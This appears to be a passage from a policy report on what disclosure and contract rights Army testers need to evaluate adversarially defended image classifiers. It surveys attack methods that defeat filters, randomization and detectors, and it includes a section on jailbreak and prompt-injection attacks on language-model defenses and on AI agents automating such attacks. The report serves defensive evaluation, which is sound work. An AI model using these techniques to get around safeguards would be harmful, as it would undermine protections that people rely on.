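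Testers don't need the live seed from a fielded unit, because an attack that works on average across random draws doesn't depend on any particular one. Athalye and colleagues assumed a white-box attacker who knows the distribution but not the values drawn during the test. Under that assumption, they broke a defense that randomly resized images to between 299 and 330 pixels and then padded them to 331. Its developers had tested it against attacks that used a small set of fixed resizing and padding patterns, and had called an attack over many more "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues sampled patterns from the whole distribution, and their attack succeeded even when it had to fool the system ten times out of ten.

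Averaging may not be necessary. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues reran attacks on five random defenses, including this one, with one draw per step instead of ten or more. The attacks still worked at least 96% of the time, though some needed more steps or smaller ones. The draws vary from step to step, so a long attack averages over them anyway. They found that extra draws per step helped only against defenses with a lot of randomness. Testers still need disclosure, because even the single-draw attacks computed their gradients through the defense's own random code.

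A test copy should also let testers set the seed, which reveals nothing about the seeds in fielded units. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues recommend fixing the randomness at one value and attacking that version first. If that fails, the attack itself is probably faulty. Once it works, the tester can gradually bring the randomness back and watch the success rate fall.

With diffusion filters, this control can change the conclusion. When Yuezhang and Wei averaged the attack direction over random draws, robust accuracy was 59%, compared with 24% when the attack and the test used the same fixed draw. The averaged direction had a correlation of only 0.17 with the best direction for a given draw. They attribute the difference in accuracy to gradient masking. The 24% figure shows how much protection would remain if someone found a better way to deal with the randomness. On the battlefield,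 accuracy would be higher against an enemy who can't predict the draw.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that randomness can also give an enemy repeated chances. If a system labels an image correctly with probability p on each independent draw, the probability that it gets N draws right is p^N. Suppose a panel gives the classifier a 30% chance, on each draw, of mistaking a farm truck for a tank. Over ten draws, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. A version that always resized by the same amount would give the same answer to the same image all ten times.

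How much this matters depends on how the system combines the ten answers. If a single "tank" label triggers an alert, a false alarm is almost certain. If the system needs at least six "tank" labels out of ten, the chance is about 5%. At the same error rate, a crew trying to get a real tank mislabeled in all ten frames would succeed about six times in a million. So testers need to know how often the system makes a new draw and how it combines the results. They can measure the 30% error rate on a sealed unit by sending the same image repeatedly, but only after finding a panel that sometimes works.

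### Training records

In adversarial training, the developer looks for weights θ that

minimize E[max L(f_θ(x + δ), y)],

where the maximum is over all permitted changes δ to a training image. In practice the developer approximates the worst change with some attack. The training record shows which attack, what limit on δ and what loss the developer used.

Testers can use the limit to decide where to start. Athalye and colleagues note that a model trained only against slight changes to each pixel gains limited robustness to changes measured in other ways. A roof panel alters relatively few pixels by a large amount, so if the contractor trained only on faint changes across the whole image, the Army would try panels first. Without the record, testers might unknowingly repeat the training attack, which the model should resist best. Carlini and colleagues' 2019 guide calls this dangerous even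 if the attack seems to be the strongest available, because the developer has tuned the model against it.

The record can also show that the training attack was weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) found that many combinations of adversarial training with another defense were less robust than adversarial training alone. If the attack doesn't reliably find adversarial examples during training, the model doesn't learn to resist stronger attacks. Thermometer encoding had this problem. Its developers trained the model with their own attack, and its accuracy was 80% against that attack but only 30% against one by Athalye and colleagues, compared with about 50% for adversarial training without the encoding.

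If a filter learns from examples, testers would want to know how the developer made those examples. According to *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (2021), developers typically make them by attacking the model without the filter, which may be one reason such filters do badly when the filter and model are attacked together. A tester who found this method in the contractor's record would know to try a combined attack.

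It also helps testers to know whether the contractor trained the model on randomly resized images. Developers do this to maintain accuracy on ordinary inputs, but Gao and colleagues show that it makes the randomization less protective. A model that gives the same answer at every size gets no protection from random resizing. In their experiments, real models also became less robust as they learned to cope with the random changes.

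If the contractor withholds the weights, testers can use the training code and data to build a substitute model, as Ge and colleagues' attacker does. The 2019 guide advises making the substitute as similar to the target as possible and training it on the same data. The Army could instead train the substitute on its own pictures of the same vehicles, but it would probably match the target less closely.

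Checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, could serve as ready-made substitutes. They would also help testers check their attacks. A checkpoint from before adversarial training should be easy to fool, so if an attack fails on it, the attack is probably faulty or some other part of the system is blocking it.

### Weights, thresholds and voting rules

The weights let a tester compute gradients for the exact model the Army is buying. Without them or a good substitute, the tester has to rely on queries. Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues say in *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) that attacks that see only labels can match white-box attacks given enough queries. However, gradient attacks generally converge within 1,000 steps, while Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that a query attack might need more than 100,000 queries. If a sealed unit handled ten images a second,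 attacking one image with 100,000 queries would take almost three hours, and attacking a test set of 1,000 images would take nearly four months.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also point out that a label-only attacker is largely unaware of any preprocessing or active defenses. An attacker can use some queries to work out the preprocessing. Active defenses are harder to deal with because they respond to the querying itself, for example by rejecting a long series of similar images. A unit with this feature could withstand the Army's tests and still be fooled by a panel that an enemy designed on another model.

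If the product includes an attack detector, the tester has to fool the classifier and the detector at once:

maximize L(f(x′), y), subject to D(x, x′) ≤ ε and s(x′) < τ.

Here s is the detector's suspicion score and τ is the threshold above which it rejects an image. Suppose τ is 0.70 and a panel scores 0.74. A tester who sees both numbers knows that the panel is close to working and can adjust it, but one who sees only "rejected" can't tell 0.74 from 0.99.

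A stricter threshold also lowers accuracy on clean images, and the 2019 guide recommends plotting this decline. Without that curve, a contractor could pass an acceptance test with a strict setting that soldiers would later have to relax because it rejected too many clean images.

Some products use a detector to decide whether to filter an input. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes one for sound recordings, and its researchers included the decision in their attack. Including it matters because an attacker might keep the detector's suspicion score low enough that the filter never switches on. The researchers did not run an adaptive attack on a rival filter, because each trial would have needed three passes through a diffusion model. They expected it to behave like a similar filter they did attack, which is plausible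 but untested.

Weights also help a tester get past detectors. Tramèr and colleagues describe an attack that picks a natural picture from another class, then alters the attack image until both produce matching values at an inner layer of the model. They found this effective against many detectors, but it requires access to the inner layers.

When several models vote, the tester needs to know the voting rule. If two of three models must agree on "tank", an attacker has to fool two models to hide a tank. If all three must agree, fooling the weakest model is enough. Tramèr and colleagues found that complicated defenses often depend on only one or two components, and that attacks aimed at those components were simpler and stronger. A tester who doesn't know the rule may spend weeks attacking a component that has no effect on the outcome.

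### The version soldiers will use

Developers often compress a model so that it fits on a small computer, such as one aboard a drone. One method, quantization, stores each weight with fewer digits, so that 0.4337 might become 0.43. Some forms of quantization also round the values that pass between layers. The 2019 guide lists quantization among the changes that can mask gradients. A tester would therefore want both the original model, to compute gradients, and the compressed one, to check whether the attack works on what soldiers will use.

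Compression could make the model easier or harder to fool, so a result for one version may not hold for the other. For research, the guide similarly recommends that developers release the exact model they evaluated. For the Army, this would mean a record of every step between the trained model and the fielded one. The record should also cover how images are processed. If a drone compresses its pictures before sending them to a server, that compression acts as another filter, even if the contractor doesn't consider it a defense.

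### Descriptions, binaries, source code and training environments

A contractor can disclose a defense in several forms. A written description is the easiest to provide, and it helps testers form ideas about what might fail. Tramèr and colleagues began each of their thirteen case studies by reading the paper that proposed the defense, then studied the source code for more ideas. Carlini and colleagues said in 2019 that a short paper can't easily specify every detail and that the code is the definitive reference. They also reported that Athalye and colleagues spent five times longer rebuilding defenses than attacking them. At that ratio, testers with six weeks would have one week for the attack, and the rebuilt defense might still differ from the contractor's.

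A binary is a compiled program that testers can run but not easily read. Running it shows how the product behaves, but it doesn't normally provide gradients, and its outputs may be misleading. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) describes a defense that randomly scales the model's scores. A tester can recover the true scores by averaging repeated queries, though a wider range of scaling requires more queries. Averaging doesn't work against the defense in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026), because it distorts the scores in a consistent direction. With the source code, testers could read the scores before either defense altered them.

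A binary is more useful if the contractor delivers it in pieces. To use backward pass differentiable approximation with the identity, a tester has to run the filter and see its output, but doesn't have to read its code. So if a filter changes images only slightly, the contractor could supply it as a separate compiled program, along with the model's weights, and withhold the source code. For a defense like thermometer encoding, the tester would also need a precise description. Withholding the source code would make coding mistakes harder to find, and a mistake can make a weak defense look strong.

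Source code is the most useful single form of disclosure, if it runs. To build their 2025 benchmark, Carlini and colleagues selected 211 papers on defenses with public code and could get the code to work for only 46. Most failures came from outdated software libraries or missing instructions. The 2019 guide recommends providing a list of everything the code depends on and a one-line command that runs the full defense on one image. A program office could ask vendors for both.

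Readable code also seems to help. In the 2025 benchmark, an AI agent broke 75% of a set of defenses that researchers had rewritten for teaching, but only 13% of those in their original code. The comparison isn't exact because the two sets contained different defenses, and AI models have improved a great deal since. Even so, the best agent on the original code got only 31 of 51 defenses to run in a usable form and could compute gradients for 22, so many attempts failed before any attack began.

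A full training environment adds the data, settings and tools needed to retrain the model. Testers could remove the filter, retrain and measure how much robustness was lost, or train a set of substitute models. Retraining is expensive, and the data may be the contractor's most sensitive asset. Testers who have the weights and working source code can run most attacks without the training environment.

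### The disclosure package

Athalye and colleagues argue that any convincing test should assume an attacker who, at a minimum, knows the model's architecture and training algorithm and can query it. For the Army's classifier, the most useful additions would be the filter in a form testers can run, the resizing range with control of the seed, and the weights. Testers could then run the real filter on the forward pass, treat it as the identity on the backward pass, and average over random sizes, all in one attack. Athalye and colleagues combined these techniques to break filters that were both random and non-differentiable.

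The table lists a fuller package. The government's right to demand each item depends on the contract.

| Item | Attack it enables | Consequence of withholding it | Is there a substitute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing filter | Backward pass differentiable approximation | Gradients are zero or useless, and attacks designed without the filter may not survive it | Often: a separate compiled filter, if it changes images only slightly |
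| Distribution of random changes, with seed control | Expectation over transformation, and checks with fixed randomness | Testers prepare for the wrong range and can't tell a faulty attack from a strong defense | Partly: estimates from repeated queries. Testers don't need live seeds |
| Weights | Exact gradients, and attacks that match a natural image's inner values | Testers need far more queries or must attack a different model | Partly: a similar model that testers train themselves |
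| Training attack, loss and limits | Attacks of kinds that the training left out | Testers may repeat the training attack and overestimate robustness | Yes: an accurate written record |
| Training data and code | Attacks designed on close substitute models | Substitutes match less well, which matters most if the weights are also missing | Partly: government images of the same subjects |
| Checkpoints | Trial attacks on a version without adversarial training | Testers have fewer ways to find faults in their own attacks | Yes, at a cost: retraining |
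| Attack detector's scores and threshold | Attacks that stay just below the threshold | Testers see only "accepted" or "rejected" | Mostly: a test copy that displays the scores |
| Rules for combining models or frames | Attacks on the components that decide the outcome | Testers waste effort and misjudge what one error means | Yes: a precise written rule |
| Deployed version and record of compression | Confirmation on the model that soldiers will use | The results describe a different model | No |
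| Working installation with instructions | All of the above | Testers spend their time on repairs | Partly: help from the contractor's engineers |

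## How much disclosure changes the measured result

Handing over the full package would burden the contractor, so it matters how much disclosure would change the Army's results. Researchers have attacked dozens of defenses after studying them closely, and measured robustness has usually dropped, often to near zero. It is harder to tell how much of each drop came from disclosure. A second attack may do better than the first because the attackers know more about the defense, put in more effort (computing time and repeated attempts), or are better at choosing an attack. The Army has to get the knowledge from the contractor, but it can find effort and skill elsewhere.

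### Ten detectors and three attackers

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten methods of detecting adversarial examples, mostly on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs of ten kinds of object. They compared three attackers with different knowledge. The first doesn't know that a detector exists. The second knows the type of detector and how its developer trained it, but doesn't have its weights. The third knows everything, including the weights.

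One of the detectors adds an eleventh label, "adversarial", to a model that recognizes the ten digits. It caught 98.5% of attacks by an attacker who did not know about it, and the model labeled half of the rest correctly, so fewer than 1% of the attacks worked. When Carlini and Wagner aimed the same attack algorithm at the defended model, every attack worked, and the changes to the images were only 10% larger than on an undefended model.

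The attacker without the weights trained a substitute and succeeded 98% of the time, but the average change was more than twice as large as with full knowledge (5.3 compared with 2.26). So knowing about the detector and its training was enough for a high success rate, and having the weights mainly made the changes smaller. A crew that covers a truck's roof with a printed panel may not need the changes to be small.

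The attacker's skill also affected the results in this study. Because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack, six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers believed, even against the unaware attacker. One detector had caught 99% of simple attacks on CIFAR-10. The best version of it that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of their stronger attacks and also rejected 28% of ordinary images.

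Another detector runs the model many times with random parts switched off and rejects an image if the answers vary too much. Carlini and Wagner's first attack with full knowledge failed, and the detector caught 60% of their examples. They worked out that their loss function was giving the attack a poor signal, wrote a different one, and succeeded 98% of the time with the same access. A team that stopped after the first attempt would have accurately reported that the defense caught most attacks by testers who knew everything about it.

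### Developers who already had full knowledge

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from one machine learning conference whose developers had all claimed robustness against a white-box attacker. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and the seventh partly. The table compares the developers' figures with the later ones for five of the nine, under the same limits on changes to the images. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, and PixelDefend uses a generative model to clean each image.

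| Defense | Images | Robust accuracy reported by developers | Robust accuracy under the later attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, without adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Image quilting and similar filters | ImageNet | Over 60% for the strongest | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |

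The developers already had full knowledge of their own defenses, so the difference between the two columns comes from skill and effort, even though people sometimes cite drops like these as evidence for disclosure. Athalye and colleagues needed the details of each defense to build their attacks, but they didn't also attack the same defenses without those details, so the study doesn't measure how many points of the drop came from having them.

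The last row shows that disclosing a defense to experts doesn't automatically lower its score, which is useful to a contractor with a good product. Cascade adversarial training doesn't mask gradients, and its accuracy hardly changed. An older form of adversarial training kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

By 2020, almost all developers were trying adaptive attacks on their own defenses. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defenses anyway, after studying the source code of every one. Both sides again had full knowledge, but the team recorded how it developed each attack, so readers can see where it used that knowledge.

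One of the thirteen defenses combines several small models. Each model makes a yes-or-no prediction about the image, and the predictions together form a code word. The system picks the class whose own code word is closest to it, so a few wrong predictions shouldn't change the result. Its developers reported 57% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1.

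Tramèr and colleagues first noticed in the published results that the defense still had almost 40% accuracy when the attacker could change each pixel by 0.5. A change that large can turn any picture solid gray, so a model choosing among ten classes should do no better than guessing. They concluded that something was interfering with the gradients.

They found the likely cause in the code. The software squeezed each model's output into the range from 0 to 1, then took logarithms of the result twice while computing the attack. This is numerically unstable. In single-precision arithmetic, for example, the squeezing function turns both 20 and 25 into 1, which erases the difference the attack needs. After the team removed the squeezing and one of the logarithms and switched to a more stable loss, robust accuracy fell below 20%.

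The team then targeted each of the nine wrong labels separately, repeated every attack from five random starting points, and counted a success at any point during an attack. Accuracy fell by roughly another 15 percentage points, to below 5%, mostly because of the extra effort. The first drop, of at least 37 points, reflects both knowledge and skill, because the team removed the unstable steps and changed the loss at the same time.

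### The SABRE bug

SABRE, which is unrelated to DARPA's SABER program, is a filter that sits in front of an adversarially trained model. A leading security conference accepted the SABRE paper in 2024. Its developers reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded 11% of the time against SABRE and 29% of the time against the previous best defense. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, changed one line of code and reduced SABRE's robust accuracy to 0%.

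The line made the attack software treat SABRE's filter as the identity function. The filter already had a usable slope, so this replaced a good signal with a poor one. Without the line, accuracy on handwritten digits fell below 5%, and it reached 0% when Carlini increased the number of attack steps from 7 to 100.

An expert could have seen from the paper that something was wrong. The reported accuracy was about 93% when an attacker could change each pixel by 0.5. On one set of speech recordings, accuracy was 84% without an attack and up to 96% with one. GPT-4 identified both problems when Carlini showed it screenshots of the paper and a checklist from the 2019 guide.

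But the paper didn't show what had caused them. It described the filter as fully differentiable and reported that SABRE was nearly as robust against adaptive attacks as against weak ones. By reading the code and writing to the developers, Carlini learned that they had used the shortcut and had never designed an attack against SABRE. They had taken "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks for each image, and said they had left attacks designed against SABRE for future work.

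Testers who rebuilt SABRE from the paper alone would probably not have copied the faulty line, and they might have broken the defense without seeing the code. They could not have rebuilt the next version from the paper, because after acknowledging the first break, the developers added a step that the paper hadn't mentioned, which rounded pixel values. The developers said they had always intended this step to be part of the defense but hadn't thought it important enough to describe.

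The SABRE developers' rounding function had slopes that pointed away from the adversarial examples. Carlini replaced those slopes with a better approximation, and his attack then succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image against a model trained with the developers' code. On images of digits, where the new rounding step turned every pixel black or white, the attack succeeded only 21% of the time. However, earlier researchers had got better protection from that kind of rounding without the SABRE filter.

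A third release rounded values in a different place and appeared to have 90% robust accuracy. Carlini left out the single line of rounding code while computing the attack, put it back for the final test, and measured 0%. The fourth release had no rounding. The standard attack raised its accuracy to 100%, so Carlini reversed the direction of the attack's steps, and accuracy fell to 4%.

For the Army's classifier, this is a reason to ask for the contractor's own attack code along with the defense, because the original error was in how the developers tested SABRE. It is also a reason to treat every update as untested, since each of Carlini's four attacks needed only a tiny change to the code, but a different one each time.

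### Experiments that vary only knowledge

To isolate the effect of an attacker's knowledge, an experimenter has to change only what the attacker knows and keep the defense and the attack the same. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this for a diffusion filter on CIFAR-10 in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*. All their attackers knew the model and its weights, but they differed in whether they also knew the random numbers the filter would use when adding noise to an image and when removing it.

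| Random numbers the attacker knew | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27% |
| Those for adding noise | 45.41% |
| Those for removing noise | 35.25% |
| Both | 16.80% |

When the attacker knew both sets, accuracy fell by about 30 points, more than twice the sum of the drops from knowing each set alone. Either source of randomness, if the attacker can't predict it, seems able to hide much of the useful signal.

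Liu and colleagues also tested the same filter with more attack effort. Running ten times as many attack steps and averaging twice as many random draws at each step lowered accuracy from 47.27% to 41.02%. On ImageNet, the same increase lowered accuracy more, from 46.92% to 35.31%, but attacking 1,024 images took about seven days on eight graphics processors.

The tester's skill also affected the result. Some earlier tests of diffusion filters had approximated the gradients to save memory. Liu and colleagues computed them exactly and averaged over ten random draws. They measured 55.96% for the DiffPure filter, whose developers had reported 70.64%, and 40.97% for another, GDMP, previously reported as 90.10%.

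The 30-point drop came from knowing the exact random numbers, which an enemy would rarely have. All four attackers already had the filter itself, which is what the Army is asking for, so the drop doesn't measure the value of disclosing a filter.

Lucas and colleagues got a different result when they fixed the random seed in DiffPure. The fixed version kept 76% of the original's robustness (67% compared with 88%), and they concluded that the denoising provided most of the protection. Their attacks and settings differed from those of Liu and colleagues, which may explain the disagreement. Lucas and colleagues also describe fixing only the noise that the filter adds at the start, and knowing that noise alone hardly helped the attacker in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

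Testers who have a diffusion filter can still fail to attack it effectively. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an attempt to approximate one filter's gradients with a second neural network. Accuracy under attack was 69%, about the same as with random noise, so the gradients were useless. A different attack on a weaker version of the filter reduced estimated worst-case accuracy to 14.1%, but it took two days on two high-end processors. Because the two figures come from different filters, the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of the better attack alone.

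Even so, it helps to know what kind of filter a product contains. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that the identity shortcut works fairly well for blurring and JPEG compression but much less well for diffusion filters.

### Defenses for language models

Developers of language models have similar trouble measuring their defenses. They try to prevent jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to produce forbidden content, and prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve such defenses and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the developers had reported rates near zero. Two defenses against prompt injection let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of known attacks, but more than 95% of attacks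 from an automated search. Participants in a competition with over 500 entrants found 265 successful attacks on one of the two and 178 on the other.

Nasr and colleagues picked the method they thought most likely to work on each defense and assumed the attacker had plenty of computing power. They say they weren't trying to measure how hard each defense was to break. Their results therefore don't separate the effects of knowledge, effort and skill. The automated search didn't need gradients, so the results are also weak evidence that testers need a model's weights.

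Other adaptive attacks have gained much less. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes a program that adapts prompt injections to the defense it faces. With GPT-4o-mini as the target, the program raised the attack success rate from 6.6% to 14.8% against one filter and from 21.4% to 36.6% against another. It had little effect on two other defenses, Progent and ROPE. Progent, unlike ROPE, also sharply reduced the share of ordinary tasks the model completed, from 46.7% without any defense to less than 7%.

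The difference between these results and those of Nasr and colleagues may come from the defenses, the tasks or the attackers. A buyer can therefore learn little from a report that a product "withstood adaptive attacks" unless it also describes the attacks.

*AutoPI* (2026) comes closer to isolating skill because it compares automated prompt injection attackers on one model and gives each the same amount of computing. The best succeeded in 84.1% of scenarios, *AutoPI*'s own attacker in 68.2%, and a third in 57.3%. But the best attacker had already trained on a related set of tasks, and its developers didn't report the resources this took, so some of its advantage may come from effort that the comparison leaves out.

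### AI agents as adaptive attackers

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need careful tuning to the defense. Carlini and colleagues tested this in their 2025 benchmark by giving AI agents the code of 51 image defenses and 1,000 images to alter for each. They counted a defense as broken if its accuracy fell below half its normal level.

The best agent, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 defenses. Agents using OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini broke three each. All the agents had the same code, so the difference came from skill. Giving an agent the paper that described a defense didn't improve the results and sometimes made them worse. For defenses with published attacks, adding the attack paper didn't significantly raise the success rate either. The agents usually got stuck before either paper could help. None broke any of the 16 defenses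 written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library.

A program office that passed the whole package to an inexperienced team might therefore get the same reassuring score as from a sealed unit.

These scores are almost two years old, and no results for current models on the same benchmark appear to be public. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review from April, still cites the 2025 figures. Agents have since become much better at related work. In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods and also worked on other models. *Claudini* proposes withstanding attacks by such agents as the minimum test for any new defense.

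*ExploitGym* (2026) tests agents on ordinary software flaws instead of adversarial examples. With standard protections switched off and a two-hour limit per flaw, an agent using Claude Mythos Preview turned 157 flaws into working attacks, and one using GPT-5.5 turned 120. Both agents did considerably worse with the protections on.

The ability to design an adaptive attack may therefore no longer be limited to a few specialists. The 2025 agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, so even a small test office could afford many attempts with a better model. An enemy that captured the code could do the same. As this skill gets cheaper, access to the internals will probably matter more, because it will more often be what an attacker lacks.

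### When attacks without the internals do better

Testers who have the internals should still attack the system from outside. Mahmood and colleagues found in 2020 that white-box success doesn't always predict black-box success.

The adversarially trained version of the thermometer encoding defense kept 80% accuracy against its developers' own white-box attack, but adversarial examples made on a different model reduced that to 67%. When an attack made without access to the defended model does better than a white-box attack, Athalye and colleagues take this as a warning that the defense is masking gradients.

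Tramèr and colleagues describe a defense whose developers masked gradients on purpose. Each layer of the network keeps only its largest values and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to an image make the output jump. The developers reported 50% robust accuracy for a version with adversarial training. A standard gradient attack made little steady progress, even with 400 steps. Tramèr's team suspected that a query-based attack would do better. Their final attack estimated the average slope from 20,000 random changes to each image and cut accuracy to 0.16%. They concluded that attacks using only a model's scores or labels can match or beat gradient attacks when a defense masks gradients.

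According to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best attacks designed on a substitute model typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually can't disprove a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%. If the Army's contractor claimed 45%, testers who used only a substitute would probably find nothing to contradict it.

Athalye and colleagues recommend running several attacks and counting an image as safe only if every attack fails on it. Suppose a gradient attack fools the Army's classifier on 500 of 1,000 images, and a query attack fools it on 300, including 100 on which the gradient attack failed. The gradient attack alone would give a robust accuracy of 50%, and the query attack alone would give 70%. Together they fool the classifier on 600 images, so the figure to report is 40%.

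### How the Army could measure the difference

None of these experiments shows how many percentage points disclosure would take off the score of the Army's classifier. The best controlled ones concern handwritten digits and the random numbers in a diffusion filter, and the ones with the largest effects compare outside experts with developers who already knew everything about the system.

The Army could measure the effect of disclosure by having two teams of similar skill attack a sealed unit for four weeks. One team would then get the internals, and both would continue for four more weeks with equal computing power. Testing a single team before and after disclosure would exaggerate the effect, because the team would also have had more time. Suppose robust accuracy is 80% for both teams after the first four weeks, and at the end it is 72% for the team without the internals and 45% for the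 team with them. About 8 points of the second team's 35-point drop would then come from extra time, and about 27 from disclosure.

Two human teams are never equally skilled, so the 27-point difference could partly reflect one clever engineer. AI agents would make the comparison cleaner. The Army could start many copies of the same agent with the same budget, give the internals to half of them, and compare the averages. It could repeat the experiment for each new version of the filter.

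## What the Defense Department can obtain under its contracts

The Army could run that experiment only if its contract let it hold the internals, copy them and attack them on its own machines. That depends on what the contractor must hand over under the contract and what the government may do with each item.

The rules are in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Defense Department's supplement to the government-wide contracting rules. The department is rewriting it. Since February 1, 2026, contracting officers have had to use the department's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27* in place of the codified text on patents, data and copyrights. For new contracts, clause 252.227-7989 combines two older clauses, -7013 (technical data) and -7014 (software). Clause -7990 replaces -7015 (technical data for commercial products), and -7993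 replaces -7018 (small-business research). Older contracts generally keep the older clauses, so testers may encounter either set. According to *Deconstructing the DFARS Overhaul*, a law firm's guide, most of the revisions to this part only streamline it and simplify the language.

### Ordering the internals

A license lets the government use something it has, but doesn't make the contractor deliver it. *Better Buying Power* (2014), a brochure for program managers from the Defense Department's data rights team, explains that the DFARS clauses do not require delivery of technical data or software, so the government has to put specific delivery requirements in each contract.

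Even if the Army paid for every line of the filter's code and has a license to use it for any purpose, the contractor can keep the source code if the contract orders only a compiled program. The license then doesn't give a tester access to the source code.

Program offices usually order such items through a contract data requirements list, an attachment that names each item, its format and its due date. Department of Defense rules require contracting officers to specify what the contractor will deliver, when, and how the government will decide whether it is acceptable. Where practical, each item gets its own line and price. For the classifier, the list could name the filter as a separate program, the weights before and after compression, the resizing range, and a command that runs the whole system on one image. To decide whether the delivery is acceptable, a government employee could run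 the command and check that it returns the expected label.

Contracting officers must normally require the contractor to correct or replace software that doesn't meet the contract's requirements. They can also withhold up to 10% of the contract price if technical data is faulty.

A program office often doesn't know at signing what its testers will need. The data rights team recommends a priced option, which fixes the price of an item now and lets the government decide later whether to buy it. A contract can also include a deferred ordering clause, which lets the government order software or technical data generated under the contract until three years after it accepts the other deliverables or the contract ends, whichever is later. "Generated" means first created in performing that contract. The clause would cover a filter the contractor wrote for the Army under the contract, but not one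 it had finished the year before the contract began.

The department's policy is to acquire only the data and rights it needs, so a program office must be able to explain why its testers need the weights. A table of the attacks that each item makes possible would be a good start on that explanation.

### Access to a contractor's repository

A contractor may offer to let government staff log in to its servers to read the code. The brochure cautions program managers that "mere access may not protect the Government's interests." It doesn't explain why, but some reasons are clear. The contractor could change a file between visits or close the account when the contract ends. The contractor could also see from its logs which parts of the defense the testers had studied. Testers who can only read the code also can't use it to compute gradients.

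The government's rights are less clear when a contractor displays code on its own server instead of delivering it. Under clause -7989, the government's license to privately funded software covers what the contractor must deliver or "otherwise" provides under the contract, and displaying code may not count as providing it. If the Army accepts access in place of delivery, the contract should state that testers may run the complete defense, attach their own attack software and keep the results.

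### The standard licenses and who paid

Once the contractor delivers an item, the government's license depends mainly on who paid to develop it. The table lists the four standard licenses for noncommercial products.

| License | Who paid for development | What government employees may do | Sharing outside the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited rights | The government paid for all of it | Use, modify and copy it for any purpose | With anyone, for any purpose |
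| Government purpose rights | Both paid | Use, modify and copy it without restriction | For government purposes, including competitive purchases, but not commercial ones |
| Limited rights (technical data) | The contractor paid for all of it | Use, modify and copy it, but not for manufacture | Only with permission, apart from exceptions such as emergency repair |
| Restricted rights (software) | The contractor paid for all of it | Run it on one computer at a time, modify it and make necessary copies | Only in narrow cases, such as emergency repair and some service contracts |

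Government purpose rights normally last five years from the signing of the contract that required the development, after which the government has unlimited rights. The parties can agree on a different period.

"Private expense" includes costs in a company's indirect cost pools, which are overheads, such as internal research, that the company spreads across its contracts. The contractor can therefore call the filter privately funded even if the Defense Department's payments covered some of that overhead. But overruns on a fixed-price contract don't count as a private contribution. If the Army agreed to pay $3 million for a filter and the contractor spent $4 million to finish it, the extra million doesn't make the funding mixed.

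The rules apply this test to the smallest practicable part of the software, such as a subroutine that performs one function, so one product can come with several licenses. For example, the Army would have restricted rights in the filter if the contractor paid for it, unlimited rights in the resizing code if the Army paid for it, and government purpose rights in the training code if both paid for it.

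Model weights are harder to divide by who paid for them. Suppose the contractor trained a model at its own expense and the Army then paid for more training on drone images. The extra training may have changed numbers throughout the file, so nobody can point to an Army-funded part as they could with a subroutine. The Army might argue that the whole file had mixed funding, and the contractor might reply that the original model is still privately funded. The problem would be smaller if the contractor had kept the changes in a separate add-on file. Under the new rules, agencies "should make the determination" of who paid. *Deconstructing the DFARS Overhaul* raises the question of whether the government, instead of the contractor, now controls how a product is divided. Settling the matter in the contract would be safer.

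The government gets unlimited rights in some information no matter who paid for the product. This includes the user manuals that a software contract requires and most technical data needed to install, operate or maintain the product or to train people. It also includes test data and analyses if the contract specified the test as part of the work. So if the Army orders a report on the contractor's own attacks against the classifier, it can show the report to anyone, even if the contractor paid for the whole defense. The contract would need to say what the report must contain, or the contractor might leave out the most important details.

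### Small-business research money

The SBIR and STTR programs, which fund research by small companies, are an exception to the funding test. The government pays, but for 20 years it gets only limited rights in the technical data and restricted rights in the software, apart from categories such as user manuals. After the 20 years, it has government purpose rights permanently.

Department of Defense rules extend the protection for SBIR research to later work that "derives from, extends, or completes" it, even if another program pays for that work. Suppose a small firm developed a denoising filter with SBIR money in 2024, and the Army's drone program pays the firm to adapt it in 2027. The adaptation could be protected until 2047, so the program office might not get broad rights in it despite paying the full cost.

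An agency may not require the firm to grant more than the standard rights, or even to negotiate about granting more, as a condition of the award. The two sides may negotiate a special license only after the award. But the standard license lets government employees run and modify the filter, so the exception doesn't prevent a government team from testing a copy that the contract requires the firm to deliver.

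### Commercial products

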